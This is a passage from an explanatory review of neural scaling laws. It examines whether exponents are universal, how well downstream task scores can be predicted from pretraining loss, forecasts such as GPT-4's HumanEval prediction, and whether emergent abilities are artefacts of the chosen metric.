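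Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data gradually more like language. The exponent for model size was 0.98 for text in which each token depends only on the one before, 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer, 0.50 for text generated by a two-layer transformer, and about 0.5 for real web pages under the same settings. The data exponent changed much less. The training set-up evidently affects the model-size exponent too, since it was 0.35 on real text with a longer context, larger batches and a more conventional way of scaling the network's initial weights and learning rates.

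### Fixed exponents and varying coefficients

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper, argue that current language models share one set of exponents whatever text they train on. Data and design would affect only the coefficients, the numbers that multiply each term. Their formula is

L = L₀ + c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ

Here L₀ is the irreducible loss, τ is training time (the learning rate added up over all steps), m is the network's width and ℓ is its number of layers. Each term has its own explanation:

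- Training slows down as predictions become confident, because softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, then produces ever smaller corrections. This gives the exponent of one third.
- A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. Doubling the width halves the interference.
- Many layers do similar work, and their errors partly average out, so doubling the depth halves that part of the loss.

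The number of parameters, N, is about 12m²ℓ, where m is the network's width and ℓ is its depth. In a network of the best shape, width and depth both grow as N^(1/3), so the exponent a is one third. In a single pass through the data, each training step uses new text, so the exponent b is also about one third. Loss then falls as compute to the power one sixth, and ten times the compute leaves 68 per cent of the reducible loss for any text.

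The evidence is best for training time. Liu and Gore used Pythia, a set of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. When they let the time exponent vary on four of these models, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37. The Pythia models cover too few widths and depths to test the other terms well. Losses from Hoffmann's experiments and from the Farseer models also agree with the formula. However, Liu and Gore fixed the exponents beforehand in the main fits, and they left out runs with too little training from Hoffmann's data.

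Two published estimates of Hoffmann's data exponent are 0.28 and 0.37. Both have been counted as close to one third, but the differences are large in a long forecast. After a 10,000-fold increase in data, the data term falls to 7.6 per cent of its original value with an exponent of 0.28, 4.6 per cent with one third and 3.3 per cent with 0.37. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each model size in Hoffmann's data separately, most of the data exponents fell between 0.3 and 0.6.

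The random walks don't count against the hypothesis, because the one-third exponent requires confident predictions and each step of a walk has about 13 equally likely next nodes. Liu and Gore say the hypothesis is plausible but needs more work, and they limit the formula to large, well-trained models.

Liu and Gore think Cagnetta's lower exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 fit early training, before predictions become confident. The two groups may also be measuring different limits. Cagnetta's experiments restrict the amount of text and leave compute plentiful, while Liu and Gore regard the number of training steps as the real constraint. Repeating Cagnetta's experiments with much more text would help decide between the two explanations. If Liu and Gore are right, the exponents for both text collections should then rise towards one third.

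If the exponents are the same for all kinds of text, a developer moving to a new kind would need only enough runs to estimate the coefficients, as an ecologist estimates c for a new group of islands. If the exponents depend on the text, the developer would have to estimate them too.

### Carrying a law to altered data

Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, try to calculate how a law changes when the data change. They start with exactly reversible transformations, such as re-encoding every token. Reversing the transformation first turns any predictor for the original data into an equally good one for the new data. They conclude that a, b and the irreducible loss stay the same, and in their tests on text, images and speech, the loss curves hardly changed.

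The argument is about the best possible predictor, whereas a scaling law describes what networks learn from limited data. Strong encryption is reversible too, but a network trained on encrypted text would first have to break the cipher. The result can therefore be relied on only for re-encodings that a network can easily undo, and the ones Han and colleagues tested were fairly mild.

For transformations that destroy information, they define the information resolution ρ as the share of the input's information about the target that survives. A value of 1 means that nothing relevant has gone. In the notation used here, their law is

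L = e + A/N^a + (B/D^b)ρ^(−ν) + κ(1 − ρ)^μ

The factor ρ^(−ν) makes the data less efficient, and the last term raises the loss floor. In the hospital text example, ρ is 0.54, ν is 0.19, κ is 2.61 and μ is 1. The data term grows by about 12 per cent, which a developer could offset with roughly 40 per cent more text. The floor rises by 1.20, which adding text would not reduce.

They tested the method on MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised hospital records. One task was to predict deaths in hospital from vital signs and laboratory results, both with added noise. The other was to predict the next token in discharge summaries, starting from a law fitted to general web text. They also tested the method on degraded photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The table gives the data exponents and the errors calculated from them.

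| Data | ρ | Original exponent | Measured | Predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs, light noise | 0.75 | 0.322 | 0.284 | 0.296 | 4.2 per cent |
| Vital signs, medium noise | 0.50 | 0.320 | 0.244 | 0.251 | 2.9 per cent |
| Vital signs, heavy noise | 0.25 | 0.323 | 0.193 | 0.182 | 5.5 per cent |
| Discharge summaries | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.325 | 0.321 | 1.3 per cent |
| Photographs, coarser values | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.197 | 0.225 | 14 per cent |
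| Photographs, added noise | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.252 | 0.277 | 10 per cent |

Han and colleagues report recovering the exponents to within 3 per cent, but only two of these six predictions are that close. The most accurate prediction, for discharge summaries, is the least informative because the exponent barely differed from that of web text. Assuming no change would have given an error of about 1.4 per cent.

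A deeper problem with the predicted exponents is that the law as written implies noise should not change the exponent, because for any fixed ρ, the factor ρ^(−ν) multiplies B and does not change b. But the measured exponent fell from 0.32 to 0.19. Han and colleagues get their changed exponents by refitting the standard formula to the losses their law predicts, and they acknowledge that the result can depend on how the fit is done. The agreement in the table is therefore weak evidence for the law.

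The rising floor is the more valuable idea, because the two rival formulas the paper tests assume that the floor does not depend on data quality. For discharge summaries, the paper predicts a floor of 4.00 and measures 4.41. The floor on web text is 2.80, so the method captures about three quarters of the rise. For the noisy vital signs, the paper gives two sets of measured floors that disagree (5.14 and 4.15 under heavy noise), so the accuracy of those predictions is hard to judge.

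To use the method, a developer needs a full set of training runs on the original data, at several model sizes, amounts of data and degrees of degradation. The new data must also resemble a degraded version of the old, with roughly as much to predict in the first place, since κ depends on that. Han and colleagues, for example, treat discharge summaries as web text with a smaller vocabulary and more stock phrases. They warn that the method may fail when the new data contain information absent from the old, and they doubt that it would work for moving from ordinary text to source code.

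She also needs ρ. When the noise is artificial, she can calculate it from the amount of noise added, but for a new body of text she has to estimate it. For the discharge summaries, comparing vocabularies gave 0.71, comparing three-word sequences gave 0.57, and the ratio of how much each text shrinks under file compression gave 0.54. These estimates produced predicted floors from 3.56 to 4.00.

### Lawful averages and particular abilities

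*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), makes the case for expecting better derivations. They point out that researchers know the equation that updates the parameters and can record every parameter and error during training, so the obstacle is complexity, not missing information. Physicists handled similar complexity in gases by describing pressure and temperature instead of individual molecules. In deep learning, they argue, the quantities that follow laws most closely are also aggregates, taken over many parameters and examples, and the loss is the leading example.

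One of their other examples is better explained than the loss law. Sharpness measures how steeply the loss curves around the current parameters. When each training step uses the whole dataset, sharpness typically rises and then hovers near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Above that level, each step overshoots the lowest point by more than the step before, and the growing swings push the parameters back towards flatter regions. Halving the learning rate should therefore double the level where sharpness settles, and experiments on several network designs support this.

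Simon and colleagues concede that most aggregate quantities obey no simple law, or don't appear to until someone plots them against the right variable. Trying different plots makes chance patterns easier to find, so a new regularity needs to be tested on networks that weren't used to find it. Simon and colleagues also judge that no existing framework can robustly predict scaling exponents in advance across realistic settings, though they cite Cagnetta's work as progress.

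Even with a complete theory of the loss, we might be able to predict little about what a model can do. Brill builds on a model in which a network learns separate subtasks, and the loss falls smoothly only because there are so many of them, of different sizes. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 3 units. The average loss then falls by 0.0003, too little to notice on a scaling curve, even though a safety evaluator might be looking for that skill. Models with the same loss could also have learned different sets of subtasks. To predict when a model will acquire a particular skill, a forecaster would need to know how often the skill is needed in the training text and how hard it is to learn, and can't get either from the loss curve.

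## Predicting task scores from pretraining loss

A laboratory deciding whether to train a larger model usually wants to know how well the model will answer questions or write programs, which pretraining loss doesn't measure directly. Forecasters often first use the scaling law to predict the model's loss from its compute, then use a curve fitted to existing models to convert that loss into a score on a downstream task (a task other than predicting text, used to test trained models). Loss is a convenient middle step because it falls smoothly even among small models whose test scores are no better than guessing.

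For the second step, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, proposed

Err = ε − k·exp(−γL)

The formula Err = ε − k·exp(−γL) relates a model's task error to its pretraining loss. Err is the share of questions the model gets wrong, averaged over a set of tasks, and L is its loss on held-out web text. Researchers estimate ε, k and γ from trained models, where ε is the error rate of a very weak model. As the loss falls, exp(−γL) grows and the error rate drops further below ε.

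For models trained on RedPajama, a large public collection of text, the fitted curve gives an error rate of 0.857 − 2.21·exp(−0.715L), where L is the loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, has a predicted loss of 2.80 and a predicted error rate of 56 per cent. A model with 6.9 billion parameters and the same ratio takes about 24 times the compute, and has a predicted loss of 2.46 and a predicted error rate of 48 per cent. If that loss forecast were off by 0.05, the predicted error rate would move by about 1.4 percentage points.

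L is the loss, not the perplexity, which equals e^L. Putting the smaller model's perplexity of about 16 into the formula would give an error rate of 86 per cent, and almost any other model's perplexity would give much the same.

Gadre and colleagues tested the method on 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on three collections of text that they had not used in the fit. The predicted average error rates over 17 tasks were within 0.05, 0.14 and 2.94 per cent of the measured ones. Predictions for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, the predicted error rates were off by 26 to 82 per cent of the true values. Overestimates and underestimates presumably cancelled out in the average.

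The smallest of those errors was probably partly luck, because leaving the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit raised it from 0.05 to 10.64 per cent. The choice of tasks also helped, because it included only the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had already beaten chance by 10 percentage points. But the average over all 46 tasks was also predictable to within 3 per cent.

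### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

Gadre's group had already trained the models whose scores it predicted. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast that OpenAI registered before training had finished, using only information available before it began. The forecast was for HumanEval, a set of programming problems that ask for short Python functions. It went straight from compute to score:

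−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, C is compute, and α and k are fitted constants. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so the method works only for problems that every model in the fit can solve at least once in many attempts.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, on which a curve fitted to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute predicted GPT-4's result very accurately. According to the report, predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

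OpenAI's advance prediction is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards, because OpenAI could not adjust the method to fit the result. But it covers only problems that smaller models could sometimes solve. A safety evaluator would often want to know when a model will first solve problems that smaller ones never do, and the excluded problems are the most likely to be of that kind. The report also shows that extrapolation would have failed on a test called Hindsight Neglect, where earlier models did worse as they got larger but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

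### Forty-six tasks taken one at a time

An average can follow a smooth curve while many of the tasks in it do not. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to Gadre's 46 tasks and plotted each one separately against loss. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line once they had transformed the loss as Gadre's formula does. Only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, met this standard. They sorted the other 28 into five kinds:

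- Inverse scaling, where scores get worse as the loss improves.
- Nonmonotonic scaling, where scores change direction, for example by falling and then rising.
- Noisy scaling, where scores improve overall but with a lot of scatter.
- Trendless scaling, where scores show no clear relation to the loss.
- Breakthrough scaling, where scores stay flat and then climb steeply.

The paper gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another reader might sort some tasks differently. The 39 per cent figure also comes from a particular set of models, none larger than 6.9 billion parameters. Gadre and colleagues had already noticed that scores on some tasks, such as the mathematics test MathQA, stayed near chance. A flat line may only mean that the task was too hard for every model in the study. Stronger models might show a trend, but the flat line would still have been useless for predicting their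 scores.

### Choices that change the trend

Models trained on different collections of text can't be compared by their own training losses, so researchers measure all of them on one validation text. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that the choice of validation text can reverse the comparison. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, models trained on RedPajama looked better than models trained on C4, a collection of English web pages, when the validation text came from C4, but worse when it was source code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, the two groups lay on the same curve when the validation text came from C4 and on separate curves when it was source code.

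The models' test scores were the same in both comparisons. C4 contains little code, so models trained on it predict code worse than their general ability would suggest. When loss is measured on code, they therefore seem to reach a given score at a surprisingly high loss. A developer choosing between the two collections would do better to train models on each with equal compute and compare their test scores, which do not depend on the validation text.

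Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared Gadre's results with those of Magnusson and colleagues (2025), who trained models on some of the same text and tested them on ten of the same tasks. They measured the C4 loss of 200 of Magnusson's checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) so that both sets of results could be plotted against the same measure. They highlight three tasks on which the two sets showed different trends.

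On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Gadre's scores changed direction as loss fell, while Magnusson's followed a clean curve. The change of trend is real, but the comparison can't show what caused it because the two groups used different model designs, prompts and numbers of worked examples, and Gadre's version of the test offered fewer answer choices. Scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, rose in both studies but differed in shape and scatter.

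The results on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, differ because the losses of Magnusson's models were too close together to show a trend, while Gadre's covered a wide enough range to show one. On Gadre's average curve, the predicted error rate falls by 19 percentage points between losses of 3.5 and 2.5, but by less than 2 between 3.1 and 3.0, which ordinary variation between models could easily hide. Finding no trend in a narrow range of losses is therefore weak evidence that loss does not predict scores.

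A faulty test can also produce a strange curve. For at least some of its experiments, Gadre's group used a version of the evaluation harness that marked wrong answers as correct on SIQA, a test of social reasoning and one of the ten tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho therefore left SIQA out of their analysis.

They note that their evidence comes from only two projects, which may share biases they missed. They also limit their conclusion to current practice and suggest that better ways of measuring and fitting might make these laws reliable, much as training neural networks went from notoriously difficult to routine.

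### Models with equal loss

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. It compared more than 6,000 checkpoints to see what alters the relation between a model's loss on general text and its loss on test questions. Changing the training text shifted the relation substantially. Changing the network design or the tokenizer had little effect, and changing model size, context length or optimizer settings had almost none.

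The table compares Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different design. All six models have about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens.

| Training text | Design | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
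| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile (without copyrighted text) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile (without copyrighted text) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

When trained on the same text, the two designs differ by at most 0.16 on the test questions. The Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have almost the same loss on general text but differ by 0.87 on the test questions. MMLU accounts for about two thirds of that gap. The model trained on C4 did slightly better on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects.

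There may be exceptions. Some publicly released models did not fall on the curves, possibly because they use the same parameters to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite work in which adding layers to a network during training changed the relationship between its perplexity and its accuracy.

In their later paper on small models, Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence, meaning that models trained on the same text have similar abilities if their loss is equal. They rely on it to compare network designs by loss alone, but accept that the abilities themselves may be hard to predict.

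Task scores can correspond to pretraining loss even if only 39 per cent of tasks are predictable. Suppose accuracy on some task falls from 40 to 30 per cent as the loss drops from 3.5 to 3.0, then climbs to 60 per cent at a loss of 2.5. Every model with a loss of 3.0 scores 30 per cent, so the correspondence holds perfectly. Someone who had only seen models with losses above 3.0 would still predict a further fall.

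The two studies also measured different things. Mayilvahanan and colleagues recorded how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, while Lourie, Hu and Cho mostly looked at whether it got the answer right. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to the wrong answers. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.30 to 0.35 while the probability of one wrong answer rises from 0.25 to 0.40, the loss on the right answer falls but the model now gets the question wrong. A Mamba model could therefore follow a smooth loss curve on the science test ARC-Challenge without ever beating chance.

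Pretraining loss predicts accuracy less precisely on noisy tasks, where accuracy scatters widely around the trend. On these tasks, models with about the same loss have only roughly equal scores.

The findings suggest that a developer can use loss to compare models trained on the same text, if she uses one validation text and one version of each test. To forecast a task's score at a lower loss, she also needs evidence that scores on that task follow a steady trend over a wide range of losses.

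One common version of the second step predicts task scores from average loss with an S-shaped logistic curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this assumes the average loss is enough to predict every task score and that a logistic curve describes the link. The first assumption is doubtful whenever the training text changes, because the average doesn't show which tokens a model predicts well. The paper instead uses a neural network to predict a model's task scores from its earlier scores and its probabilities for individual tokens.

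### Forecasts for larger models

A close fit to early results is a poor guide to how accurate these forecasts will be. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, to predict its HellaSwag score at the end of training, about 18 times further into training. The curve based on loss had an R² above 0.9 in the early period but overestimated the final score by about 9 percentage points. A measure built for the task missed by only 0.3 points. The paper attributes the difference to loss not being specific to the task, which makes its relation to the score more likely to drift as training continues.

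Some researchers avoid the middle step altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the two-step method adds the errors of one fit to those of the other. They fit a power law directly to the logarithm of accuracy, after adjusting multiple-choice scores for guessing:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the adjusted accuracy, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The formula was fitted to models trained at 20 tokens per parameter and used to predict the accuracy of others with up to 6.7 times the compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, but it was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The fit excluded results less than 5 points above chance, so the method can't be used until a model has made some progress on the task.

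van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, try to get round this by making the test easier. They show each model part of a worked solution, or combine its predictions with those of a stronger model, so that even small models solve some problems. They then fit one formula to accuracy at every combination of model scale and amount of help, and set the help to zero to forecast the ordinary score. From models with at most a thousandth of the compute, the method that used a stronger model predicted a GSM8K score of 25.9 per cent to within 3 percentage points. A standard curve was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models with a tenth of the compute.

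In all three studies, the researchers made their forecasts after the larger models existed. Keeping a model out of the fit stops its score from changing the fitted constants, but the researchers may still know the score when they choose the formula. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose their type of curve after plotting the accuracies of whole series of models, including the largest. Their main comparison also leaves out series in which every model scored above zero, where a standard curve would have had more nonzero scores to fit. A registered forecast for a model still in training would be a harder test of the method.

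### After post-training

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining, a stage called post-training. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful answers more likely. Two copies of one pretrained model can score differently after different post-training, so pretraining loss alone can't predict the finished model's score. It might still be informative if the post-training stays the same.

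OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. That training rewarded answers that people preferred, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of later methods that reward correct solutions to hard problems.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) offers some evidence that a combined law is possible. It combines a formula for pretraining loss with fitted functions that predict each model's progress during reinforcement learning. The paper fits the law to models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters and reports low errors for two sizes left out of the fit, 32 and 410 million, which both fall within the fitted range. It also refits the law without the largest models and treats the resulting error as the minimum error for any forecast beyond 680 million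 parameters.

Like the species-area law, the learning curve seems to transfer only partly, keeping its shape in larger models but not all of its constants. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted learning curves for mathematical reasoning to models with up to 32 billion parameters and applied them to one with 72 billion. The curve matched well after the researchers set two of its constants specifically for the larger model.

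The hinted forecasts also covered four series of post-trained models, three from the Qwen family and one from Gemma. Across these and the pretrained series, hinting cut the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. Scores can evidently remain predictable from size within one developer's series of post-trained models. But these forecasts use parameter count, not loss, so they don't show that a loss-based curve would transfer from one post-training method to another.

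Giving a model a calculator can raise its arithmetic score without changing its parameters, and therefore without changing its pretraining loss. A curve that predicts scores from loss can therefore apply only to models tested with the same tools.

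## Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. For example, if every small model scores no better than guessing on a task, a curve fitted to their scores is flat and does not predict a larger model's success.

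One reported example of emergence was short arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 models and Google's LaMDA models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 68 billion for LaMDA. Another example was Word in Context, a test of word meaning on which even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that its network design was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without a major change in design.

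Wei and colleagues thought that the scale at which an ability appears can vary between models. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. PaLM's better training data is a possible reason. A parameter threshold found in one laboratory's models may therefore not hold for another's.

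In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo identified two features of claimed emergent abilities. Sharpness means that the ability goes from absent to present almost at once, and unpredictability means that nobody could foresee the scale at which this happens. They argued that both can come from how researchers score the answers, even if the models improve smoothly.

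### Ten tokens that must all be right

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it earns the point with probability p^10.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
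| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five errors but raises the score by only 11 percentage points, while going from 0.80 to 0.95 removes only one and a half errors but raises the score by 49 points.

A small test makes the early progress even harder to see. On 100 questions, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 has about a 91 per cent chance of getting none right. An evaluator would need about 10,000 questions to expect ten correct answers.

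Schaeffer and colleagues add an assumption about scale, that the loss per token on the task falls as a power law in the number of parameters N. The chance of getting n tokens right is then

exp(−n(c/N)^k)

where c and k are constants. On the usual plot, where equal steps along the axis multiply model size by equal factors, a longer answer doesn't make this curve steeper. It moves the same curve to the right, so more of the available models land on the flat part. If k is 0.3, going from a score of 0.11 to 0.90 takes about 30,000 times as many parameters, whatever the length of the answer. Doing it with ten times as many would require k to be about 1.35, so the loss on the task would have to fall much faster than pretraining loss does. On this formula, exact scoring explains why small models score near zero better than it explains a steep rise afterwards.

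Multiple-choice questions need a separate explanation, since the answer is a single choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score that rises steadily with the logarithm of model scale, and a test that awards a point only when that score passes a threshold, so the point appears all at once. This produces a jump on one question, but a whole benchmark would jump only if many questions crossed their thresholds at about the same scale. If their difficulty varies widely, the average will rise gradually.

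### Scoring the same answers again

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When the researchers counted only exactly correct answers, performance on answers of four or five digits appeared to jump as model size increased. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. Under this metric, performance improved smoothly.

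They also generated more test questions. On the larger test, even the smallest model got more sums exactly right than it would by chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. This is good evidence about GPT-3's arithmetic, because the explanation made several separate predictions and all held.

Their evidence about other tasks is less direct. On BIG-Bench, more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed by hand appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench scores used those metrics. They also point out that searching many combinations of task, metric and model family may turn up some jumps by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but their figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to about 88,000.

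"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports experiments designed to produce sudden jumps in vision tasks where none had been reported before. In one, small networks learned to compress and rebuild photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the measure was instead the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. A similar jump appeared with handwritten characters when networks received credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly. These experiments show that the choice of metric alone can produce apparent emergence, but they do not show that it produced the cases reported for language models.

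Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the paper, he and his co-authors make the weaker claim that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, and they do not deny that language models can have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that remain under smoother metrics

Wei and colleagues had already considered the role of the metric. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved with scale even among small models whose scores were still close to chance. They thought the question remained open, because they could not predict from the loss at what scale the scores would start to rise.

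Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on one mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of their 12 test sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese set called C-Eval, and GSM8K in both languages), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually.

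Du and colleagues checked whether the metric was responsible by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval by the probability that a model gave to the right option. Like accuracy, this probability stayed flat until the loss fell to about the same level. They did not repeat the check on the mathematics problems, where answers can be several tokens long and Schaeffer's p^n argument would apply most directly.

Du and colleagues also found that the Brier score, a smooth metric that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear, can improve even when a model gets no better at picking the right answer. The score adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5, and a model that always gives each option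 a probability of a quarter averages 0.75, though neither can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Du and colleagues suspect that only the largest LaMDA model did better than this kind of guessing, but they had to guess how Schaeffer's group had scaled its scores.

Their own results look more like a late start than a sudden jump. Even so, a forecaster with only models whose loss was above 2.2 would have seen a flat line for both accuracy and the probability of the right answer. The value 2.2 is specific to their text and tokenizer, so another laboratory could not simply adopt it.

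A model may also be able to answer a question correctly before it can choose the matching letter. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) link jumps on MMLU to models learning the multiple-choice format. Their main finding is that whether a model succeeds at a task can depend on chance. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds at each size (a seed fixes a model's initial parameters and the order of its data). At many sizes the models formed two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models generally rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trains only one model at each size will therefore probably see a jump.

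The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. They found a similar split in language models. They gave random values to the last layers of Qwen2.5 models, then trained 80 copies on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they didn't produce valid choices, while others reached chance or better. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better. This mostly shows that copies varied randomly in whether they relearned the answer format, and the experiment altered finished models instead of training new ones from scratch.

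Zhao and colleagues also cite Schaeffer's paper for the claim that 8 per cent of the emergent cases on BIG-Bench stay emergent. This misreads the paper's 92 per cent figure. The remaining 8 per cent appeared under other metrics, and the paper does not show that they would stay emergent if the metric changed.

The clearest jumps occur during training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds at each size. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it uses. The researchers recovered most of the improvement by copying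 the new patterns of 16 attention heads (the components that produce these patterns) into the earlier checkpoint.

A scoring threshold cannot explain a sudden jump in the probability itself. But these jumps are mostly on single prompts, and they occur during training rather than as model size increases. Larger models learned the sequence task earlier on average and more reliably, and all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The average over many such prompts could still rise smoothly if each is learned at a different time.

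Sharp jumps on whole benchmarks may be uncommon. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a study in which none of twelve benchmarks showed one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence.

### Whether a claim of emergence can be wrong

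Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish a weak and a strong version of the idea that scale increases ability. The weak version is that loss falls as a power law in compute. They call this falsifiable, because loss could stop falling, but uninteresting, because few people would care about loss if it had no connection with what models can do.

The strong version is that new cognitive abilities appear sharply and unpredictably as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider this more important but not falsifiable, because it doesn't predict exactly which abilities will appear or when. If a model with ten times the compute shows nothing new, a defender can always say that the next ability needs a hundred times as much.

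They are too dismissive of the weak version. As they acknowledge, engineers use it to decide how large a model to train, and loss predicts scores on some tasks, including 39 per cent of those Lourie, Hu and Cho examined. The weak version is also harder to refute than they suggest, since a laboratory can blame a disappointing loss on poor tuning.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's objection to the strong version is sound, but a laboratory could largely answer it by making a dated prediction. Suppose its existing models all score between 23 and 27 per cent on MMLU. Before training the next one, it announces that by the end of June a model with ten times the compute will score at least 40 per cent, and it names the harness and scoring rule. A score of 30 per cent would show that the prediction was wrong. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend registering predictions in advance and using several metrics.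 OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 was not such a test, because it covered only problems that smaller models could sometimes solve.

However, if the prediction came true, the ability would have been predictable, so it would not count as emergent under the strong version. Wei's definition avoids this problem because it requires only that extrapolating from smaller models' scores would have missed the ability. A forecaster can still use other evidence, such as the pretraining loss at which similar tasks began to improve. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* mentions another method, in which researchers train small models further on the task so that the ability appears at a smaller scale, then fit a law to the shift.

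One successful prediction would support a claim about only one ability. Testing whether scale regularly brings new abilities would require a record of many predictions, including the failed ones. Zhao's results make such a test harder. If seven in ten models of a given size acquire an ability, one model without it doesn't refute a forecast of 70 per cent, and a laboratory is unlikely to train its largest model ten times to check it.

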